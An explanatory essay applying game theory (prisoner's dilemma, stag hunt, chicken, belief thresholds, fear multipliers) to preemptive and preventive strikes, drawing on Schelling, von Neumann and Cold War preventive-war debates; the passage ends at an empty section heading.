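# Striking First: Prisoner's-Dilemma Reasoning, the Carrier Battles of the Second World War, and When Mutual Restraint Holds

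## What is a preemptive strike, and which games describe the choice?

A preemptive strike is an attack by a party that expects its rival to attack very soon and wants to strike first. The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) begins his treatment of the subject in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a householder who hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot in self-defence. The burglar may think that the householder intends to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on.

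Go-first logic is the argument that each side should attack because the other may attack first. It can apply without weapons or even enemies. Schelling found the same structure among business partners who could each run off with the joint assets, and in a gang under police pressure, where some members may kill others to stop them informing and the others may inform to save their lives. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, an early version written for the RAND Corporation, Schelling (1958) asked whether this kind of fear can build up between two rational players or only between nervous ones. He noted that if each side prefers peace even to a successful surprise attack, neither has any basic reason to attack, so it is not obvious where the fear would come from.

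### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A state makes a preemptive strike when it expects an attack and wants to strike first. The standard example is Israel's strike on Egypt in June 1967, which began the Six-Day War. Israel expected an Egyptian attack. A state makes a preventive strike to fight a rival now, before the rival becomes a greater threat. When Israeli aircraft bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq had no nuclear weapon, but Israel worried that it might have one some years later. The political scientist Jack Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war as a state's use of force to forestall a shift in the balance of power against it.

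The choice between "preemptive" and "preventive" has legal weight. Most international lawyers accept a strike against an attack that is clearly on its way, but reject one against a danger that might arise at some unknown date. After Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, the Israeli military called the attack preemptive. An essay in the legal forum Just Security cast doubt on both labels and treated the attack as a new phase of an armed conflict already under way. Terry Gill, a professor of military law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025) that the Israeli strikes, and the American ones that followed, had much more in common with preventive war. He saw no public evidence that Iran was preparing a nuclear attack, and negotiations were still going on when the bombing began.

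Commanders already at war also race to hit the enemy first, as the carrier admirals of 1942 did. Their problem resembles the householder's in some ways, but they are no longer choosing between peace and war.

### Four payoffs

Whether the argument for striking first is sound depends on how much each outcome is worth. Suppose two rivals must each choose to hold back or strike without seeing the other's choice. There are four possible outcomes, and a letter stands for one side's payoff in each.

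| | The rival holds back | The rival strikes |
|---|---|---|
| This side holds back | P | S |
| This side strikes | F | W |

P is the payoff of peace, and W is the payoff of a war in which both sides strike. If only one side strikes, it gets F and the other gets S. The letters F, W and S come from the economists Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008), whose paper *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* assumes throughout that F > W > S. The first-strike advantage is F − S, the gain from attacking before the rival does instead of after.

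These payoffs have to include everything a side cares about, not only military results. In October 1973 Israel again had military reasons to hit Egypt first, but it waited because the political damage from striking first would have outweighed them. An analyst who counted only aircraft and tanks would have overestimated F.

From here on, each side's payoffs are P = 10, W = 3 and S = 0, with F set at either 12 or 8. The units are arbitrary. The order of the four payoffs alone determines which game the two sides are playing, but their sizes matter when a side has to weigh the chance that its rival will strike.

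### Three games

Suppose F is 12. If the rival holds back, a player gets 12 by striking and 10 by holding back. If the rival strikes, the player gets 3 by striking and 0 by holding back. Striking is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other player does. The rival has the same payoffs, so both strike and each gets 3, although each would have got 10 if both had held back.

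Any game with the order F > P > W > S is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately. In Schelling's version, each can confess to a moderate crime they committed together or accuse the other of a serious one. An accuser goes free unless the other accuses him too. A player who really has these payoffs and will play only once should strike. Promises do not help unless somebody can enforce them, because a side that fully trusts its rival's promise still gains 2 by breaking its own.

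A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual attack is an equilibrium because if one side alone stopped striking, its payoff would fall from 3 to 0. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either side could raise its payoff from 10 to 12 by attacking. An equilibrium can therefore be a bad outcome for everybody in it, as it is here, where both sides get 3 instead of the 10 they would get from mutual restraint.

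If F falls to 8 and the other payoffs stay the same, striking is still better against a rival who strikes, by 3 to 0, but holding back is now better against a rival who holds back, by 10 to 8. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria in which the players do not randomise, one where both hold back and one where both strike. This is a stag hunt, which requires P > F and W > S. The image comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts, while each could leave to catch a hare alone. A player in a stag hunt should do whatever it expects the rival to do. A belief threshold is how confident the player must be that the rival will hold back before it does the same, and risk dominance is a way of comparing the two equilibria when the rival's choice is in doubt.

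The householder and the burglar are in a stag hunt, and so are the two players in Schelling's numerical example. He gave joint peace a value of 1, a successful surprise attack 0.5, simultaneous attack 0, and being surprised −0.5. He assumed that two rational players who both see these numbers would choose peace. But he admitted that this was questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, since somebody might then break discipline "just to be on the safe side".

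An informal agreement can help more here than in the prisoner's dilemma. Schelling pointed out that if the two sides could talk and check that they understood each other, neither would have a reason to cheat. But as Baliga and Sjöström (2011) explain in *The Hobbesian Trap*, every player wants the rival to hold back, including a player who has already decided to attack. In the running example, a side that means to strike gets 8 if the rival has lowered its guard and 3 if it has not. A promise of peace on its own is therefore weak evidence of peaceful intent, although Baliga and Sjöström also show that messages that don't themselves change the payoffs can sometimes prevent war when committed aggressors are rare.

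Chicken has the order F > P and S > W. The name comes from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell likened nuclear brinkmanship to it. The running numbers make W larger than S, so for this case alone the two are swapped, giving F = 12, P = 10, S = 3 and W = 0. Striking is better against a rival who holds back (12 to 10) and worse against one who strikes (0 to 3), so a player should do the opposite of what it expects from the rival. There are again two equilibria without randomising, and in each exactly one side strikes.

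Chicken suits a crisis in which giving way to a limited attack would hurt less than the full war that would follow from answering it. It does not suit the burglar example, because a side in chicken that expects an attack has a reason to hold back, whereas in the burglar example that expectation is a reason to shoot first. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes chicken as a model of "preemption and deterrence", but "preemption" there is best read as moving early so that the rival backs down, rather than shooting because the rival is about to shoot.

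In another possible ordering, P > F and S > W, so holding back is dominant and the problem disappears. Secure nuclear forces come close to this. In *Nuclear deterrence* (INFORMS, 2017), Harrison Schramm gives each side 0 if both wait and −10 if both launch. When each side has submarines and airborne bombers that would survive an attack, a lone launch has the same result as a joint one, so F, W and S are all −10. Waiting is then never worse than launching, and striking first gives no advantage.

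In Schramm's second case, one side's arsenal is small enough for the other to destroy, so the stronger side does better by launching whatever happens. The weaker side can see this and may decide to use its weapons while it still has them. The running example gives the same result if one side has F = 12 and the other F = 8. The side with 8 would much rather have peace, but it knows the side with 12 will strike regardless, and it prefers 3 to 0. Both sides therefore strike, even though only one has prisoner's-dilemma payoffs.

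### Two motives for attacking

Two separate reasons to attack underlie the three games. The predatory motive is F minus P, the gain from attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful. The preemptive motive is W minus S, the gain from attacking a rival who is going to attack anyway. Chassang and Padro i Miquel named these motives, but in their model peace can continue for many periods, and they compare F with the value of lasting peace rather than with P.

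| Game | F − P | W − S | Equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (F = 12) | 2 | 3 | Both strike |
| Stag hunt (F = 8) | −2 | 3 | Both hold back, or both strike |
| Chicken (W and S exchanged) | 2 | −3 | One side strikes |

The preemptive motive is equally strong in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The games differ in whether a side would attack a rival it trusted completely. In the stag hunt it would not, so peace is an equilibrium only in that game. The first-strike advantage is a poor guide to this difference because it is large in both games, 12 in one and 8 in the other. Two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma only if surprise is worth more to them than peace, and evidence that surprise would bring a large gain on the battlefield does not establish that.

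Kitts, Leal and colleagues (2016), who study cooperation among companies in *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, call the two motives greed and fear, but explain that these words refer to the same payoff differences and not to emotions. For example, a state that expects to grow weaker may put a low value on peace, because peace now leads to a dangerous position later. It can then have F > P, and so a predatory motive in the technical sense, without wanting anything its neighbour owns. A one-shot table therefore represents a preventive strike through a low P.

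The distinction is old. Baliga and Sjöström trace it to Thucydides, who gave greed, fear and honour as the causes of war, and to Hobbes, who wrote that men invade for gain, for safety and for reputation. In Thucydides' history of the war between Athens and Sparta, envoys from Corcyra make a largely preemptive argument, urging the Athenians to act because Sparta is bound to fight them in any case. Envoys from Corinth make a preventive argument, telling the Spartans that if they wait they will face a stronger Athens. In later work on bargaining, Baliga and Sjöström give the two fears separate names. A state that wants only security falls into a "Hobbesian trap" if it attacks because it expects a first strike, and into a "Thucydides trap" if it attacks because its rival is becoming too powerful.

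Much of the disagreement about striking first is over which motive drives the attacker. Someone who treats a rivalry as a prisoner's dilemma must believe that each side would attack even a rival it knew to be peaceful. The mathematician John von Neumann is often said to have seen the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union this way. If the rivalry is seen as a stag hunt instead, one can fully accept that waiting is dangerous and still think that peace would last if each side could trust the other.

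The two readings can also lead to opposite advice about weapons. Suppose both sides in the prisoner's dilemma build up their arsenals, and the added destructive power lowers F from 12 to 8, W from 3 to 1 and S from 0 to −4. The predatory motive falls from 2 to −2, so neither side would now attack a rival it trusted. The preemptive motive rises from 3 to 5, so a side that does not trust its rival has more reason to attack. Chassang and Padro i Miquel find that if both sides know all the payoffs, whether peace is possible depends only on the predatory motive, and more weapons always help to deter attack. If each side has even slightly different private information about the value of peace, it also depends on the preemptive motive. They argue that very destructive weapons, such as nuclear bombs, will then usually still deter attack, while weapons of intermediate power, such as semi-automatic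 guns, may make war more likely.

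## Did the prisoner's dilemma make nuclear attack rational?

Writers on the Cold War often credit John von Neumann with the argument that the United States should have attacked the Soviet Union at once because the two were in a prisoner's dilemma. Von Neumann founded game theory with the economist Oskar Morgenstern and later became the US Air Force's principal adviser on nuclear weapons. In *Schelling, von Neumann, and the Event that Didn’t Occur*, the economist Alexander Field (2014) sets out the argument at length. He thinks its logic is sound, and that the peace that followed shows people do not behave as it assumes.

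### The case for immediate attack

Suppose the United States must decide today whether to attack or wait, without knowing what the Soviet Union will do. If Soviet leaders plan to wait, a surprise attack may destroy their weapons on the ground and end a threat to American cities that would otherwise last for decades. If they are about to attack, an American strike destroys some of the weapons that would have hit the United States. Attack is therefore dominant, as in the running example with F = 12, and American leaders need not guess Soviet intentions. Soviet leaders can reason the same way, which gives the Americans a reason to expect an attack. Waiting until tomorrow does not help, because the United States will face the same choice after giving the Soviet Union another day to act.

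Field points out that this argument holds for almost any military balance. The stronger side should strike to destroy its rival's forces and command system while it can. The weaker side should strike because surprise is its best chance and it will lose its weapons if it waits for the stronger side to attack. But a weaker side that prefers peace should strike first only if it expects an attack. In the early 1960s, when satellite photographs showed how few missiles the Soviet Union had, some strategists, including Thomas Schelling, worried that American superiority might itself provoke a Soviet first strike.

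### What von Neumann said

The evidence that von Neumann wanted an early attack is fairly good. *Passing of a Great Mind*, Clay Blair's 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, describes him as one of the few scientists who advocated preventive war. Blair quotes him as saying in 1950, "If you say today at 5 o'clock, I say why not 1 o'clock?" Blair does not name anyone who heard this. *Life* printed it only after von Neumann's death, although *Prisoner's Dilemma*, an American Heritage review of William Poundstone's book about him, dates the magazine's quotation to 1950. An essay on the history site Bunk says that von Neumann was fond of provocation and may have made the remark for effect.

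There is much less evidence that von Neumann reached this view through a prisoner's dilemma. His 1944 book with Morgenstern does not contain the game, which nobody had yet described formally. In *Explaining the Long Peace*, a reply to Field, the political scientist Frank Zagare (2018) quotes Poundstone's opinion that probably nobody around 1950 explicitly saw the conflict as a prisoner's dilemma. Poundstone thought that if von Neumann pictured it as a game at all, it was more plausibly a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A zero-sum game cannot be a prisoner's dilemma, because it has no outcome that both sides prefer to another.

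Blair reports different reasons. Von Neumann held that the world had grown too small for independent nations, that world government was inevitable, and that it could not come while Soviet communism dominated half the globe. With the Russians, he said, it was "not a question of whether but when". Somebody who believes this can argue for striking first without using the prisoner's dilemma. If war is certain, waiting leads to a later war against a better-armed enemy instead of a peace worth 10, so striking now looks better. This is an argument for preventive war, and it depends on the forecast that war will come anyway.

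Other strategists of the time gave the forecast a mathematical form. *MAD with aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013), which uses the Cold War to ask whether extraterrestrials would attack Earth, summarises their reasoning: if war always has some chance of starting, it will eventually start, and it will be more destructive the later it comes. Korhonen calls the logic mathematically sound, but it holds only if the danger persists. If the chance of war is 1 per cent every year, war becomes more likely than not within 70 years. If the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the total chance of war never reaches 2 per cent.

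Field reports that von Neumann, near the end of his life, told the philosopher Hilary Putnam he was certain there would be a nuclear war and that everyone would die from it. A country that struck first in such a war would gain nothing by doing so.

### Selfish players, a disarming strike and a single round

Field's version of the argument works even if war is not inevitable. Field assumes that the players are rational and self-regarding, meaning that they prefer more material goods to fewer and life to death, and give no weight to what happens to anyone else. Such an attacker is not deterred by the enemy's deaths and need not fear revenge, because a selfish victim gains nothing by taking it. Field imagines the commander of an American missile submarine after a Soviet strike has destroyed New York, Chicago and Los Angeles. Firing back would kill thirty million people within half an hour and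 achieve nothing. A rational, selfish commander would therefore not fire, and a Soviet planner who knew this would not fear retaliation.

But a selfish government may still rank P above F, simply because even a successful nuclear war would be very bad for its own country. The players in a stag hunt can be just as selfish as those in a prisoner's dilemma.

The argument also holds only if a first strike has a good chance of disarming the rival. Field writes that von Neumann was right to see a prisoner's dilemma so long as there was "some possibility" of destroying the other side's weapons or its will to retaliate, but that condition is too weak. If a strike that disarms the rival is worth 12, one that fails leads to the war worth 3, and peace is worth 10, then attacking a peaceful rival is better than peace only when the chance of success is above seven in nine, or about 78 per cent.

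American estimates did not suggest that an atomic attack would quickly remove the Soviet threat. Until August 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, but its army could have overrun much of Western Europe. Gian Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000) describes a 1949 study of an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities, written for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services. The study put the damage at 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and warned that the attack might make the Soviet public more willing to fight. A year later the National Security Council's *NSC-68* (1950), a secret review of American strategy, concluded that the United States could probably deliver a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war".

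Finally, the players must meet only once. A player who expects more rounds may hold back today so that the rival will hold back tomorrow. Field argues that nuclear rivals cannot rely on this, because the first attack may leave no one to play another round. Zagare agrees that an all-out nuclear war would happen only once, but denies that this makes the whole relationship between the superpowers a prisoner's dilemma. Every day for four decades they had to decide again whether to attack, and only an attack would have ended the repetition.

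### Preventive war in Washington

Many American officials reached von Neumann's conclusion without game theory. Air force thinkers had argued since before the Second World War that no defence could stop every bomber, so the best protection was to destroy the enemy's bombers before they took off. Atomic weapons made this seem urgent. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make nuclear weapons before that country could threaten it.

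Gentile found the same idea in official papers. In December 1947 the board that had evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini reported, "Offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense." It wanted the armed forces to be ready to use them before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs forwarded the report to President Harry Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets, noting that the decision was political and his to make. In a covering letter, Defense Secretary James Forrestal drew attention to a proposed law that would make it the president's duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uncovering the Real Dr. Strangeloves*, the Air Force commander Curtis LeMay and other military leaders proposed a first strike after the first Soviet test in 1949, and Truman refused.

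Some officials publicly argued for preventive war. In August 1950 Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said that the country should be willing to go as far as "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". Soon afterwards General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview, and the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Few Americans agreed with them. In polls that Field cites, 15 per cent wanted to declare war on Russia in July 1950, and 13 per cent agreed in September 1954 that the country should go to war while it still had the advantage in nuclear weapons.

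Not everyone Field counts among the advocates wanted an immediate attack. William Laurence, the science correspondent of *The New York Times*, proposed in 1948 telling the Soviet Union to shut its atomic plants or face all-out war. Winston Churchill favoured threatening to destroy those plants unless Soviet forces left East Germany. Historians still argue over whether the philosopher Bertrand Russell, also on Field's list, supported more than such a threat. An ultimatum offers peace to a rival that complies, whereas a player for whom attack is dominant would attack anyway.

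The proposals continued in private under President Dwight Eisenhower. In 1953 a committee under the retired general James Doolittle suggested giving the Soviet Union two years to come to terms or risk nuclear war. In May 1954 a study group of the Joint Chiefs proposed "deliberately precipitating war" in the near future, before the Soviet Union had enough hydrogen bombs to seriously threaten the American mainland. Eisenhower turned both proposals down, and that autumn he approved a policy paper that rejected preventive war and any attempt to provoke the Soviet Union into starting a war. Truman's government had already committed itself in NSC-68 to changing the Soviet system "by means short of war".

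Neither Truman's nor Eisenhower's policy ruled out nuclear war. Gentile warns that Truman's memoirs overstate the role of deterrence in the late 1940s, since the war plans of those years aimed to win by destroying Soviet industry. Eisenhower rejected preventive war but was prepared to strike preemptively if a Soviet attack on Western Europe was about to begin. The plan his administration left in 1961 provided for such a strike with 3,423 nuclear weapons, and planners expected it to kill 285 million Russians and Chinese.

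### Does the peace refute the argument?

Field sees two ways to explain why the attack never came. Either the superpowers were not in a prisoner's dilemma, or they were, but their leaders did not act as self-regarding players would. He chooses the second and concludes, "Deterrence works because we are human, not because we are entirely rational." In his view, evolution has given most people an inhibition against striking first and a readiness to take revenge even when it gains them nothing. Deterrence needs both, because each side must pass up a profitable attack and fear a retaliation that would be pointless by the time it came.

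Field's best evidence comes from 1961. The United States then had about ten times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and American intelligence estimated that four of the Soviet missiles were operational. During the Berlin crisis that year, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen developed a plan for a first strike on Soviet forces. President John F. Kennedy considered it, but the government rejected it even as a contingency. In September Schelling ran war games at Camp David, with Kaysen and Henry Kissinger among the players, and could not provoke either team into using nuclear weapons. Field reasons that if American leaders were ever going to act on the argument for attack, they would have done so then.

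The same events also fit the explanation that Field sets aside. Kaysen estimated that five to thirteen million Americans might die and warned that a few surviving Soviet weapons could wipe out New York and Chicago. Given those risks, a wholly selfish government could prefer peace. Eisenhower thought that even an acknowledged victor would be unable to maintain representative government for at least two decades. Field concedes in a note that, by most reasonable standards, a country could not come out of a nuclear war better off. If so, F was below P, and restraint was not irrational.

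Some advocates of attack avoided this problem by measuring victory differently. General Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, told the strategist William Kaufmann that if two Americans and one Russian were left at the end of the war, "we win". On that measure, F can be higher than P however many Americans die. But it is a strange measure for a self-regarding player in Field's sense, who is supposed to prefer life to death.

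### Zagare's game with retaliation

Zagare argues that peace could have been rational even if both sides ranked the four outcomes exactly as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the ordinary game, the victim of an attack never gets the chance to hit back. Zagare instead uses a game he developed with Marc Kilgour, in which both sides still choose at the same time, but if only one attacks, the other can then retaliate or give in. Retaliation leads to the same war as a simultaneous attack.

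With the payoffs from the running example, the victim gets 3 by retaliating and 0 by giving in, so it retaliates. The attacker can foresee this, so it expects 3 instead of 12 from striking a side that has held back. Peace brings 10, so both sides hold back. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each side would want to carry out its threat if the moment came. The game has a second such equilibrium in which both sides attack at the start, so Zagare has shown that rational players can keep the peace, but not that they will. He and Kilgour also found peaceful equilibria when each side doubts whether the other would retaliate.

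Field's example of the submarine commander casts doubt on the 3 in this calculation, because if firing back achieves nothing, the victim has no reason to prefer retaliation to giving in. Zagare answers that a player who would rather give in than fight has the preferences of chicken. Moving first does help in chicken. With the chicken numbers, the first player attacks and gets 12, and the second gives in, getting 3 instead of the 0 from fighting. Zagare thinks that if von Neumann had any game in mind, it was probably chicken.

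He also denies that a one-shot prisoner's dilemma implies that a country should strike first, because moving first gives a player no advantage. If one side chooses and the other responds, both still attack and each get 3. This is a good objection to the urgency of von Neumann's remark, but not to attacking, which is still the dominant strategy. Field and Zagare disagree mainly about what a devastated country would want to do next, and four decades without a nuclear attack cannot settle that. Zagare leaves open whether deterrence contributed to the peace, since one or both superpowers may never have wanted to attack.

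### Which game did Schelling have in mind?

Schelling defended deterrence against the advocates of attack, but his interpreters disagree about which game he thought the superpowers were playing. Field considers the prisoner's dilemma central to the problems Schelling worked on, even though *The Strategy of Conflict* hardly mentions it. Zagare thinks Schelling started from the game of chicken, which he used in his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in chicken, so on Zagare's reading Schelling had to treat leaders as rational when a threat deterred them and irrational when they made one.

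S. M. Amadae (2015) gives a third account in *Deterrence*, a chapter of her book *Prisoners of Reason*. She says that Schelling first assumed both superpowers wanted to coexist, which would suggest an assurance game (also called a stag hunt). He then modelled the standoff as a prisoner's dilemma because the stakes were so high and neither side could be sure of the other's intentions. In her view, this taught strategists to treat a country that wanted only security as if its first choice were to attack a peaceful rival.

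Amadae argues that this choice doomed Schelling's defence of mutual assured destruction, the policy of keeping the peace by ensuring that each side could destroy the other even after a first strike. If a rival will always exploit restraint and will not believe a threat of pointless revenge, the only deterrent left is readiness to fight and win a nuclear war at every level. President Jimmy Carter made that readiness official American strategy in 1980.

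Schelling's numerical example of surprise attack is a stag hunt, so it does not fit Amadae's account. But the mistake she describes is real, whoever made it. Uncertainty about a rival's intentions is a reason to fear waiting, though it does not make a country better off attacking a rival that is in fact peaceful.

The case for immediate attack assumes that attack is dominant, which requires both F > P and W > S. Fear of a Soviet strike supports only W > S. For F to exceed P, a successful strike on a peaceful rival must leave the attacker better off than peace would, after counting any retaliation by the survivors. In the running example, F exceeds P by 2, so attack is no longer dominant if retaliation lowers the attacker's payoff by more than 2. Each side then has a reason to strike only if it thinks the other is likely to.

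## Why might two sides that both prefer peace still attack?

In a stag hunt, neither side would attack if it fully trusted the other not to. Governments rarely trust a rival that much, so each has to judge how much doubt it can accept before attacking becomes the safer choice.

### The belief threshold

Let q be the probability that the rival will strike. A side that holds back gets P with probability 1 − q and S with probability q. If it strikes, it gets F or W with those same probabilities. Holding back is better on average when

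(1 − q)(P − F) > q(W − S).

On the left is the loss from attacking a peaceful rival, multiplied by the chance that the rival is peaceful. On the right is the preemptive motive, multiplied by the chance that the rival is about to attack. Solving for q gives the belief threshold:

q < (P − F) / [(P − F) + (W − S)].

With P = 10, F = 8, W = 3 and S = 0, the threshold is 2 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. A side that puts the chance of attack at 30 per cent should hold back, and one that puts it at 50 per cent should strike. At exactly 40 per cent, both choices are worth 6 on average.

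If being struck alone is worse, with S = −5, the threshold falls to 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. A 30 per cent chance of attack is now enough to make the side strike, even though it values peace as much as before and gains no more from surprise. Making a surprise attack more rewarding also lowers the threshold. With S back at 0 and F raised to 9.5, the threshold is about 0.14, even though the side still prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. Once F exceeds P, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the side should strike even if q is zero.

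Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, states the same rule in terms of odds. Holding back is the better choice only if the odds of being attacked are lower than the loss from attacking a side that would have held back, divided by the loss from holding back against a side that attacks. In the running example those losses are 2 and 3, so the odds must be below 2 to 3.

Risk dominance applies this test to a player who has no idea what the rival will do and so treats the rival's two choices as equally likely. Holding back is then worth 5 on average and striking 5.5, so striking is risk dominant, even though each side would get 10 from peace and only 3 from war. In any symmetric stag hunt, striking is risk dominant when the belief threshold is below one half, or equivalently when F + W is greater than P + S. If S were 2 instead of 0, the threshold would be two thirds and holding back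 would be risk dominant.

Game theorists have disagreed about how much weight to give risk dominance. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined it, proposed in 1988 that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the equilibrium that is better for both. Harsanyi withdrew that view in 1995 and adopted risk dominance as the test. But the even odds that risk dominance assumes are only a starting point for a player with no information, and a government that has watched its rival for years usually has some.

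### Do fears compound?

The threshold treats q as fixed, but the rival's decision depends on what it expects this side to do, which depends on what this side expects the rival to do. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling looked for a model in which these mutual expectations act as a "multiplier" that increases a small initial chance of attack, even when both players are rational.

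Schelling began with a list of probabilities. The first was the chance that a player's rival really prefers to attack, the second the chance that the rival thinks the player really prefers to attack, the third the chance that the rival thinks the player thinks the rival does, and so on. Combining them would give a total probability of attack. Schelling rejected this method because each probability is a separate guess, unconnected to the one before it, so the list stops only when the player tires of guessing.

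He then tried a model with only two such numbers, which are each player's probability of attacking when it should not. A player might do so because it is irrational, because somebody has misjudged its payoffs, or by accident. Both players know both probabilities. Apart from these lapses, they choose peace whenever it is the best outcome for both.

In this model, fear rises suddenly once either player's chance of a lapse passes the belief threshold. With the payoffs in Schelling's numerical example, where peace is worth 1 and a joint attack 0, that threshold is 0.5. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of a lapse, both still choose peace, and the chance that each attacks stays at 20 per cent. If one player's chance is 80 per cent, the other attacks in self-defence. The first player foresees this and attacks too, so war is certain. With the running payoffs, the threshold is 40 per cent.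 Both sides still try to keep the peace when the chance of a lapse is 39 per cent, but both attack deliberately if it is 41 per cent on either side.

A player who can see that the basic danger is too small to justify an attack can also see that the rival has reached the same conclusion, so it has no reason to become more afraid. Schelling got a similar result when the players took turns. The chance of a lapse builds up over many turns, so a 5 per cent chance at each of ten turns comes to about 40 per cent overall. If the overall chance is large enough, the first player attacks at once. Otherwise, nobody chooses to attack.

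In one variation, a side can gain by being unable to surprise its rival. Suppose one player has a 60 per cent chance of a lapse and the other 20 per cent. The steadier player attacks, the other foresees it, and both get 0. If the steadier player could not achieve surprise, it would no longer gain by attacking, both would choose peace, and its expected payoff would rise to 0.08. Schelling compared this to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on a shared vault, where if one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

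Fears do compound if people act out of nervousness. Suppose the householder and the burglar are each more likely to shoot the more frightened they are. Each grows more nervous as he sees the other become nervous, so both become more likely to shoot. Schelling thought this matched the original intuition, but it describes a physical reaction, and he wanted to explain a decision. He found one possible case in a committee whose members need different amounts of evidence before they vote to attack. If chance also affects which members attend, the probability of a majority for war can rise smoothly with the danger.

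### False alarms

A single rational decision-maker with a warning system can behave in the same way. The system's operators may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for an attacking plane and "retaliate" against a rival who has done nothing. Spending more on the system can reduce both errors. With a fixed budget, demanding less evidence before responding makes a missed attack less likely but a false alarm more likely.

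A government that becomes more afraid has good reason to demand less evidence before it attacks. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, even though it has not decided to attack. Its rival is then in greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence in turn. Schelling had trained as a macroeconomic modeller, and this feedback works like the Keynesian multiplier, in which one person's spending becomes another's income. Suppose each side raises its chance of a false alarm by half of any rise in the other's. If one side's chance first goes up by 4 percentage points, it will eventually rise by about 5.3 points in total, and the other side's by about 2.7. If each side responded more than one for one, the increases would grow with each round instead of levelling off.

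This happens when each side can see how sensitive the other's warning system is and adjusts to it. Schelling also considered two sides that know each other's equipment but not the instructions given to the operators. They can end up at the same levels of sensitivity, and both would be safer if both systems were less sensitive. If the two sides are equally likely to attack deliberately when they should not, and must have identical systems, the best agreement is to have no warning system at all. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because a rival cannot inspect how long an officer will wait to be sure, and a side may discover a violation only when war begins.

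Schelling found that rational players' fears can compound, but only under strong assumptions. In his model, a false alarm leads to the same full attack as a deliberate decision, and he left out the time commanders might use to check the alarm. A side that can survive the first blow has less need to act before checking. Greater alertness also does not always raise the danger. If a rival gets better at detecting attacks, a mistaken launch is less likely to surprise it, which gives the other side a reason to be more careful.

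### A few real aggressors

In the model with lapses, each player knows exactly how dangerous the other is. Decades later, *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) dropped that assumption and derived the multiplier without relying on warning systems or nerves. Two countries decide at the same moment whether to build new weapons. Each knows how large the financial, political or moral drawbacks of arming are for itself, but not for its rival. Nearly all possible governments prefer mutual restraint but would arm if they expected the rival to. A small fraction would arm whatever the rival did. The model can also describe a choice between attacking and holding back.

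The running example can show how fear spreads. P is still 10 and S is still 0, but now suppose that 5 per cent of possible governments are committed attackers, for whom F is above 10. For the other 95 per cent, F is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 10, and W is always 5 less than F. The other 95 per cent all prefer peace to a successful surprise. Their belief thresholds run from 0.8 for the most reluctant (F = 6) down to nearly 0 for those with F just below 10. The government used earlier, with F = 8 and W = 3, is in the middle, at 0.4.

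The committed attackers will strike, so every government faces at least a 5 per cent chance of attack. Governments with thresholds below 0.05 will therefore strike too, which brings the share of attackers to 11 per cent. Those with thresholds below 0.11 should then also strike. Repeating the argument raises the share to 18 per cent, then 26, 36, 48, 62, 79 and 99, and finally to everyone. These are steps in one government's reasoning and need not be separated in time. Two governments that both want peace thus attack each other with certainty, because neither could rule out that the other was one of the 5 per cent committed to attacking.

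The result depends less on the number of aggressors than on how the other governments differ. If the other 95 per cent all had a threshold of 0.4, or had thresholds ranging from 0.2 to 0.6, a 5 per cent danger would not lead any of them to attack, and peace could last. Fear can spread to every government only if, at each step, there are enough slightly more aggressive governments to frighten the next.

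Baliga and Sjöström call this requirement the multiplier condition. Let c be a government's cost of arming, d the loss from being unarmed against an armed rival, and F(c) the probability that the rival's cost is no higher than c. (This F is unrelated to the payoff F.) The condition is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c. A government then prefers to arm if it expects every government with a lower cost to do so. When the condition holds, an arms race is the only equilibrium, however rare the committed aggressors are. When it fails, and the gain from being the only one armed is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some governments do not arm.

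The condition holds if all costs from zero up to some maximum below d are equally likely. It fails if governments with low costs are rare enough. Fear also leads to attack only when each government is unsure of the other's payoffs. If everyone knew that one government had the ordinary payoffs, with a threshold of 0.4, that government could hold back despite a 5 per cent danger. Its rival would know this and could hold back too, unless it was a committed attacker.

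This is an answer to the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued in 1978 that such spirals happen partly because leaders do not understand them. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, leaders understand the spiral perfectly and still cannot escape it. For this to happen in practice, a government would have to believe that its rival could be almost anything from a near-aggressor to a near-pacifist, and that the rival was equally unsure about the government. It would also have to follow the reasoning through many steps. Experiments can test whether people do this.

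### When talk helps

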